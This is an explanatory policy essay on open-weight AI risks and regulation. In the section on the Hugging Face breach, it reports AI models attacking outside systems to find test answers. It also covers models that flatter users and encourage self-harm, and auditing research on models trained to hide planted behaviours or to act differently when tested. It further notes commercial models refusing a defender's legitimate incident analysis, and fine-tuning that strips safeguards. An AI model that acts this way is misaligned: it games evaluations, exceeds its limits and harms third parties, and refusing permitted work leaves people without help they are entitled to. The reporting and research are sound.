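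Monitoring lets a developer act against misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had used a downloaded model instead, its developer would have had no record of their activity.

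Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

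### What six months of testing is worth

Because a release is permanent, waiting can be worthwhile even when releasing at once would probably do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would bring its users $6 billion in benefits over two years, after which better models would replace it. The model has a 4% chance of having an unnoticed dangerous ability, which would cause $100 billion of harm over the same period. Benefits and harm both build up evenly. Six months of tests would catch three in four dangerous models and never fail a safe one.

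| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Test for six months, then publish if the model passes | $4.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Offer a closed service now, test it meanwhile and withdraw it if it fails | $5.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion |

Publishing the weights now is better than never publishing them, but waiting to test the model first is better still. Users lose a quarter of the benefit during the delay, but the chance of releasing a dangerous model falls from 4% to 1%. A developer that can withdraw its model has no reason to wait, because it can run the tests while customers use the service. Publishing the weights gives up the advantage of keeping that choice open, which economists call "option value".

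Publishing at once would be better than waiting if the chance of danger were below about 2%. If half the harm would happen anyway because attackers could use another model, the first two choices would be almost equal, at about $4 billion each. The example leaves out harm after the two years, when published copies would still exist.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies that second complication with a mathematical model. Withholding weights delays only people who can't get a similar ability another way. A government or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security staff could do none of these. Keeping a model closed might therefore hold back defenders more than the most capable attackers.

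Commey compared four policies: permanent closed access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44%, the head start in 31%, closed access in 18%, and immediate publication with few safeguards in 7%. These shares are not the probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for closed access rose to 32%.

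Casual misuse is misuse by people who would not bother to find a substitute. Closed access was best in 2.5% of cases with the least casual misuse and 38% of cases with the most. This supports Amodei's argument about biology, since the unskilled loner he worries about is the sort of person a restriction would delay.

### Software patches and vaccines

When a software company learns of a flaw, it can often write a patch and send it to every customer within days. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the company, perhaps before the attackers do. A biological virus, by contrast, spreads by itself while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine, and make and deliver enough doses for billions of people.

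In his reply to the industry letter in July, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that he feared a "strong attacker-defender asymmetry" in biology. Attackers with sufficiently capable models might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines remarkably fast, within a year of the outbreak, but more than a million people had died by then.

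Amodei is more hopeful about hacking, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough. Other researchers disagree about this. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons for expecting attackers to win: they need only one flaw, they can easily repeat failed attempts, and organisations such as hospitals are slow to install patches. But in its own experiment, AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests, and the two sides' success did not differ by a statistically significant amount when a defence counted only if the service kept running.

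But those defenders were on duty throughout, unlike those at many real organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with organisations at the "trailing edge" of security. It cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's view that AI will probably speed up the discovery of flaws and leave more complex products to defend, though it may also help people design safer products.

Commey's model gives a formula for whether a head start would be long enough. If defenders finish their protections at an average rate of *μ* per year, and attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of *λ*, the chance that defenders finish first, within a head start of *τ* years, is

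*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so that *μ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 4. A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps, so even an available patch would often not be installed in time.

In biology, defenders have their best opportunities before the attack. RAND recommends obstacles at every stage of an attacker's path, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that companies don't supply dangerous sequences. According to the 2025 forum post, much stricter screening could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that could help develop new weapons. If governments required such screening, models could be more capable before releasing them became too dangerous. Amodei supports a screening requirement in addition to safeguards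 on the models, and in January he noted that the United States had no federal requirement.

### Closed models fail too

Critics point out that closed models have many of the same problems. Amodei accepts that users can jailbreak every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. During tests in 2026, closed models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's later broke into the systems of three unnamed organisations. Just Security reported that neither company noticed at the time.

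No rule guarantees that closed laboratories will keep their safeguards either. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, and for some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering customers. Amodei worries that competitors will go without such filters to save money.

Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a closed laboratory can usually repair a failure by banning an account, improving a filter or withdrawing a model, and each repair protects against later attempts. These repairs work against jailbreaks and misuse but not against theft, because a stolen copy can no more be recovered than a published one, although fewer people are likely to have it. A laboratory can also lose control more slowly through distillation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to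 weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The possibility of theft or imitation makes keeping a model closed less valuable, but not worthless. If thieves or imitators are likely to catch up within months, a restriction provides only that much delay. Anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to publish should therefore also want strict security rules for the laboratory that keeps it.

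### Earlier warnings

Earlier warnings of danger were not followed by disaster. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared a wave of misuse, which did not come when it eventually published the whole model. When Anthropic warned about biological weapons in 2023, critics replied that search engines already provided the same information. A US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* compares the present alarm with the American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s.

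These episodes are good evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against the risk of rare disasters. If open models added a 0.3% chance of a pandemic each year, 997 years in 1,000 would pass without one, so we would learn almost nothing from a few quiet years. This also makes the claim very hard to disprove. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in 2026, tries to make the fear testable by setting out nine predictions that events could prove false.

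Some less catastrophic harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Criminals and states have also used AI in cyberattacks, though they have used closed models too, including Anthropic's.

### Who wants which limit

The argument that release is irreversible supports checking a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights. Most of the proposals in Congress instead restrict use, for other reasons.

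Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He feared backdoors, hidden behaviour that a particular input can trigger, and wrote that "auditing produces limited assurances". The November House report by Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Senator Josh Hawley had earlier proposed broader limits on access to Chinese AI.

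Officials have considered milder pressure. In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in a report published by The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In July the New York Times had reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same report said Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. In public, both companies emphasise other measures.

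Anthropic wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. OpenAI wants a national framework for evaluating new models but has not explained how it would treat open ones. Anthropic also appears to favor stricter rules than OpenAI does. Axios reported that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

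Input controls have the widest support. Anthropic and Cotton both want tighter limits on chips for China, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill that could lead to sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models. More than 100 researchers proposed a different input control in *Science* in February. They would restrict access to a narrow set of new, sensitive pathogen data so that developers could not easily train biological models on it, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Most biological data would stay open, and the models could stay open too.

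A general release ban has no comparable group of supporters, and may be becoming less likely politically. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said in an interview for *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) that he wants the United States to lead in open models.

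## The case that restrictions would hold back safety work

Even the 2025 forum post that estimated a death toll from open models rejected campaigning against them, because outside researchers use them to learn how to make AI safe. If that is right, a restriction would hinder safety research as well as cost money. How much it would hinder that research depends on which studies need access to a model's weights, and whether they need a model as capable as Kimi K3.

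### What outsiders can do only with the weights

A user of a closed model sends text and gets text back, but someone with the weights can also see the activations, the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another as it works on an answer. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from these numbers, for example, whether a request is harmful. They can also alter the activations, which is called steering, and see how the answer changes. This helps them find out whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it.

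Researchers also train flawed models on purpose, calling them "model organisms" after the mice and flies that biologists breed for study. Because they know which flaw they planted, they can check whether a detection method finds it. The training takes little data and compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training one misaligned model took 4,100 examples and 20 to 75 minutes on a single chip.

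Downloaded weights also stay the same, so other people can repeat an experiment. Closed models can change or be withdrawn, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since become unavailable, so nobody can check the result on them.

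Open weights let researchers fine-tune a model as an attacker would and see what it can then do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model. Researchers also use it to test safeguards built to survive fine-tuning, like those in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can do some of this on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But the developer chooses which models to offer and can refuse the training data.

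Michaelov and colleagues sort research questions by the access they require, roughly as follows.

| What the researcher wants to do | With a closed model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare two models | Only if the version stays fixed and the model can be separated from the filters and hidden instructions around it | Yes |
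| Explain a behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The first row covers much of safety work. For example, someone can show that a jailbreak exists without having the weights. The last row is marked "sometimes" because explaining where a behaviour came from may require the training data or code, which most open-weight developers don't release.

### Studies that depended on open weights

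In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it.

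With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI model write many fragments of text, which the flawed model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised average success on some of the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one kind of steering, meant to make the models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

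This slightly complicates the case for open weights. The researchers needed weights to build their 56 models, but the tools that worked best did not need them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for medical models with planted biases. Three tools that use a model's internals helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

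Probes have a clearer practical use, because a company can run one cheaply on every request its model receives. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether a developer could predict how well a probe would work before building it. They trained probes on 20 open models from five families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad example below a randomly chosen good one, so that guessing scores 0.5. For one family, telling true statements from false ones, the lowest achievable error was about

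*E* = 0.15 × *N*<sup>−0.22</sup>,

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size therefore cut the error by about 14%. Formulas fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied whether models can tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had reported that the ability grows steadily with model size. Manek, who has no university or company affiliation, tested 11 open models, with more sizes in each family, and found no such pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, a probe's score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.71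 in the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.73 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell steadily as model size increased.

Manek's small workshop paper uses one set of 400 questions, so it hardly settles the matter. But it shows that open weights can help by letting an independent researcher test a published claim about the insides of AI models without asking any company for permission.

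### Whether an older model would have served

AuditBench, Wu and Wei, and Manek all used models well behind the frontier. Llama 3.3 was more than a year old when AuditBench appeared, and Kimi K3 is nearly 40 times larger than the biggest model that Wu and Wei tested. A ban on releasing new near-frontier models would not have stopped any of this work. Many university groups could not run Kimi K3 anyway. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, a point that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make about criminals in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* but that applies equally to academics.

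A restriction on using Chinese models would have done more damage. Eleven of Wu and Wei's 20 models and six of Manek's 11 belong to Qwen families, and Qwen 2.5 was the longest series of sizes in both papers. Congress or the Commerce Department could avoid most of this harm by exempting research. The measures officials considered in July were aimed at companies, but a vague warning could also make university lawyers nervous.

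Whether small models are a good guide to large ones matters more for future work. They seem to be for probes, at least from one size to the next, but may not be for awareness of being tested. Manek's probe worked best near the last layer of Qwen 2.5's 3-billion-parameter model but near the first layer of the 32-billion one, so a researcher who used the small model to decide where to look would have chosen the wrong layers in the large one. If the most worrying behaviours appear only in very capable models, outsiders will need such models to study them, and these are the models Amodei is most reluctant to see published.

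### The Hugging Face breach from the defenders' side

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked it to find answers that would help them pass a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to the disclosure, the attackers used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

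Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The security team then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading commercial models. This meant submitting the real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published the month before, on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and it did not send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

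Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that a later report from Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account, in which the team credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with deciphering most of the attackers' disguised commands.

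According to Hugging Face, its staff contained the attack by closing the way in, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling the stolen credentials, while GLM-5.2 helped them find out what the attackers had touched. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, goes further and credits the Chinese model with containing the attack.

The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model was good enough to take over. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the job needed a model as good as GLM-5.2, because the disclosure doesn't compare it with an older or American one. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to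 have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Still, the case is a strong argument against barring American companies from using Chinese models. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so such a rule would have kept the defenders from using GLM-5.2 without hindering the attackers.

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* proposes relaxing the limits on security work in the best closed models and helping American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones. Relaxing the limits would have helped Hugging Face without any open weights. But if Anthropic relaxed its filters for everyone, attackers would benefit too. To avoid that, it would have to know in advance which customers were defenders, and those customers would still have to send it their logs.

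### Many eyes

Open-source programmers have long argued that the more people read a program, the sooner somebody notices its mistakes. As the programmer Eric Raymond put it, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The July letter from the technology industry, on Microsoft's website, applies the same argument to AI. Its signatories wrote that open weights let a broad community examine models, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that open-source software had shown that transparency can be "more secure than obscurity".

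Publishing weights lets more people examine a model. But Casper and colleagues report that several major developers of open models don't consistently promise not to sue researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way.

People who inspect a model's weights cannot read them like source code, in which a programmer can find and understand the line that sends a user's password to a stranger. The weights are billions of numbers, and no single one means "favour this country". In AuditBench, the agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had something hidden in it, but with its best tool it still failed 42% of the time. A team of people with more time would presumably do better than that agent, which ran on a small AI model with a limited budget, but they would usually have to start without knowing whether there was anything to find.

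Flaws are also harder to repair, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues concede that corrections to an open model work only if users choose to adopt them. The concession is significant because several of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2. Some customers ignore updates to ordinary software too, but a software patch usually removes the mistake, while further training often only hides what a model has learned, and more training can bring it back.

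The "many eyes" argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because fixing a flaw only helps if users install the corrected version. A hospital whose model gives worse advice to older patients has every reason to install it, but an attacker whose model will help with a cyberattack will keep the old copy.

Restrictions could also hold back safety work that doesn't depend on patching anything, because researchers can try out methods on open models that closed laboratories then use on their own. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that this happens frequently. Probes are a likely example, since Wei works at Anthropic, and a company that knows how probe error falls with size can plan how to monitor its next closed model.

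### "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models could make AI less safe. If a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled equipment, where nobody can audit what they do. He accepts that the same weights that give poorer countries some independence also let people remove the safeguards.

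His evidence is that people evade other rules about AI. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. However, neither example involves a ban on weights, and the survey asked about public AI services, many of which are closed models with their own safeguards and monitoring.

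The argument that restrictions would reduce supervision is stronger for customers who rent an open model from a cloud company, which can supervise them, than for people who run one on their own computers, whom nobody is watching now. A ban would make those people's copies illegal but no less visible. Suppose 100 companies use a Chinese model through American hosts, and a new rule makes hosting it too risky. If 70 move to closed models and 30 download the weights or go to a host abroad, the authorities can see less of what those 30 do than before. Whether the rule has made anyone safer depends on what those 30 were doing.

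Gomes objects to restriction without a governed alternative. He thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people under supervision, though not those determined to evade it. Requiring tests before a model's release would give people much less reason to hide, because models that pass would remain available.

### Deeper access to closed models

Closed laboratories can reply that safety research doesn't depend on publishing weights. Their own staff can read and alter a model's activations and train flawed versions of it. They could also let chosen outsiders do this on the company's computers, while keeping the weights in-house. That would give researchers access to the most capable models in existence, which open weights rarely provide because open models are usually a few months behind.

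Vetted access lets researchers run an experiment but doesn't automatically let sceptics repeat it, and the laboratories' own choices suggest that it isn't a complete substitute for open weights. Several of the researchers behind AuditBench work at Anthropic, yet they built their flawed models on Llama and released them for others to use. If they had used Claude, anyone wanting to check the results or try a new detection method would have needed Anthropic's permission.

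OpenAI gave outside researchers deeper access after the Hugging Face breach, when it brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). The two groups worked on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, according to the security news site breached.company. The lack of payment helps their independence, but the assessment concerned one incident, began after the harm was done, and involved only groups that OpenAI chose to invite. Retraining the models or publishing altered copies would go beyond assessing their behaviour.

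Ordinary researchers get much less access. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed-model provider that let users choose an exact version, committed to keeping old versions available and gave trustworthy assurances on both points. These are modest requests, which a company could meet without revealing any weights. Access to activations, or permission to train flawed versions, seems to be rarer still and to depend on individual arrangements. No public register shows how many outsiders have it. A government that restricted open weights could require laboratories to give such access to researchers chosen by somebody else. Without that requirement, a laboratory could end the access whenever the findings became inconvenient.

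## The case for tests, chip controls and limits on distillation instead of a ban

Many people who worry about dangerous models would rather regulate models by what they can do than by how they are released. They think a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus should be checked regardless of who built it and whether people download or rent it, and that models without such abilities need no special rules. Tech Policy Press made this argument against July's industry campaign. It agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea but disagreed that their developers should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

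### Anthropic's three measures

In a reply published that month, Anthropic matched three measures to Amodei's two fears: that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and that powerful models will help attackers or behave in ways nobody intended.

Amodei thinks the most direct measure is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern known as the scaling laws. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. Fewer chips would also mean fewer dangerous models trained where American law does not apply.

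Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so a laboratory can use it to build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow, which partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thinks a laboratory that distills another laboratory's model can follow a few months behind but not overtake it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

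Finally, developers would have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei concedes that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to this, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

Only the tests follow the principle that rules should depend on a model's capability, since chip controls and limits on distillation depend on who is building it. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic itself sells to American government and defence customers. Anthropic's objection is therefore to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm says this may be right as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument". Someone who doesn't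 share that view of American power can accept the tests and reject the other two measures.

### What would trigger a test

The easiest threshold to apply is the amount of computing used in training. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the old American rule on closed weights. A model that has learned from a stronger teacher may also be more capable than its own training would suggest. A computing threshold would therefore miss some of the cheap,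 capable models at the centre of the dispute.

The alternative is to measure ability directly, using a short screening test to decide which models need a full one. Mishcon de Reya interprets recent British government tests as suggesting that the important measure is how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier. But if the threshold rises with the frontier, a model will eventually no longer need testing, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Exempting it makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime or attackers already have something equally useful.

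Some people would regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules can be as burdensome as rules for models, and often more so. Regulating uses would also do little about the dangers Amodei describes, since making biological weapons is already illegal.

### Testing a model that people can change

A test of an open model has to cover what it can do after someone removes its safeguards. Suppose an open and a closed model have the same knowledge of dangerous biology. A rule that requires both to pass testing would stop only the open one. The closed model passes because its developer's filters block the answers, while the open model fails because the testers remove its refusals with an hour of fine-tuning, as an attacker would.

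A neutral test could work as a ban, because if every highly capable model has some dangerous ability, no highly capable open model can pass. Critics could fairly call the result a release ban, even though the test would have measured a real difference between open and closed releases. How often this happened would depend on the pass mark. More open models would pass a test of marginal risk than a test of capability alone.

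Developers could pass a test by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by using the modular training methods that AE Studio and Anthropic have studied and that Amodei calls promising for open models. Unlike a ban, a test would give developers a reason to use such methods if they work.

Testing every modified version of an open model would be impractical. Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Ten teams, each testing one model every working day, would need about 60 years to test them all. A regulator would have to test the original model thoroughly, including what fine-tuning can bring out, and treat small modifications as covered. It could ask for a new test when somebody uses a great deal of computing power on a modification or adds sensitive data,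 such as records of dangerous viruses. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to answer insurance questions would not need a new test. But testers of the original model can only check for the effects of fine-tuning methods they know about.

### Who decides, and what happens after a failure

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security, which describes both plans, says the job would ideally go to a neutral international agency whose findings every government accepted.

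An industry body would have the expertise, but the largest laboratories might dominate it. A government office has weaknesses too, as the June order against Anthropic showed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the order followed a warning from an Amazon researcher, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed to officials. Jassy may well have been right to do so, but a company with large interests in AI had prompted a decision that rested on no published standard. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for any company to steer the outcome.

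The Just Security proposal would keep a model off the American market until it passed testing, and withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. Withdrawal works for a closed model, and the developer can fix the fault and try again. But withdrawing an open model would stop only American hosts and law-abiding companies, so nearly all the protection has to come from the test before publication. A developer whose open model failed that test could still retrain it, offer it as a monitored service, or give it to selected defenders first.

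An American agency can't make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing it, but once the weights are public, the agency can test them without the company's help. It could not do that with a closed foreign model. Just Security notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. The National Law Review reports that CAISI earlier judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months before it.

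The threat of losing American customers might persuade some foreign developers to submit models early. China similarly requires companies to show the country's internet regulator that a model meets strict content rules before they offer it to the Chinese public. But if a developer publishes a model before it is tested and the model then fails, the United States can only restrict its use. Amodei's own objection that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses would then apply. Testing foreign models for market access would do more to protect companies from hidden flaws in the models they buy than to protect the public from attackers.

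Stopping publication would require the cooperation of the developer's own government. In China, Beijing's proposed export rules could provide the legal means to do it. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the rules as a sign that China wants others to know it can shut off its open models, though it is not doing so now.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act already treats open models more lightly until they become powerful. It sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and excuses open ones from some of the paperwork. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and describe how the model is built.

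| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Open model | Either kind, with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold to the category because of their abilities or reach. By the calculation above, Kimi K2 falls below the threshold and would keep the exemption unless the Commission added it.

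The Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original did. This exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including anyone who does so to remove safeguards.

Unlike the American proposals, the Act lets developers evaluate their own models and publish them without an outside tester's permission. The Commission can investigate later and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but that power is of little use once the weights are published. Europe has accepted weaker protection at release in exchange for a lighter burden on developers.

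### Whether weights are speech

A compulsory American test may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get the government's permission before they speak. If publishing weights is speech, a test that developers must pass before publishing may be such a rule.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment usually doesn't protect the distribution of weights. Programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, he writes, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are models of "pure speech" and deserve the strictest protection. Under that view, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling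 interest and was narrowly designed to do so.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position closer to Rozenshtein's. A chatbot may call Paul the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees, so its answer is hard to see as one person's message to another. The essay accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

Since the courts have not settled this, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof there. The June letter, by contrast, gave no details of the concern behind it, according to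 Anthropic.

Whether a restriction survived in court would also depend on the reason for it. A narrow test for help with biological weapons has a good chance of surviving even strict review. The Manhattan Institute also lists propaganda among the risks of Chinese models, citing a government finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. A ban for that reason would be much harder to defend, because in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by mail.

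### The evidence against Moonshot

The allegations about Kimi K3 began in February 2026, before the model existed, when Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechInformed reported that Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of them. Anthropic linked Moonshot to these exchanges partly because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

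NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable and described an internal platform that let the company switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips.

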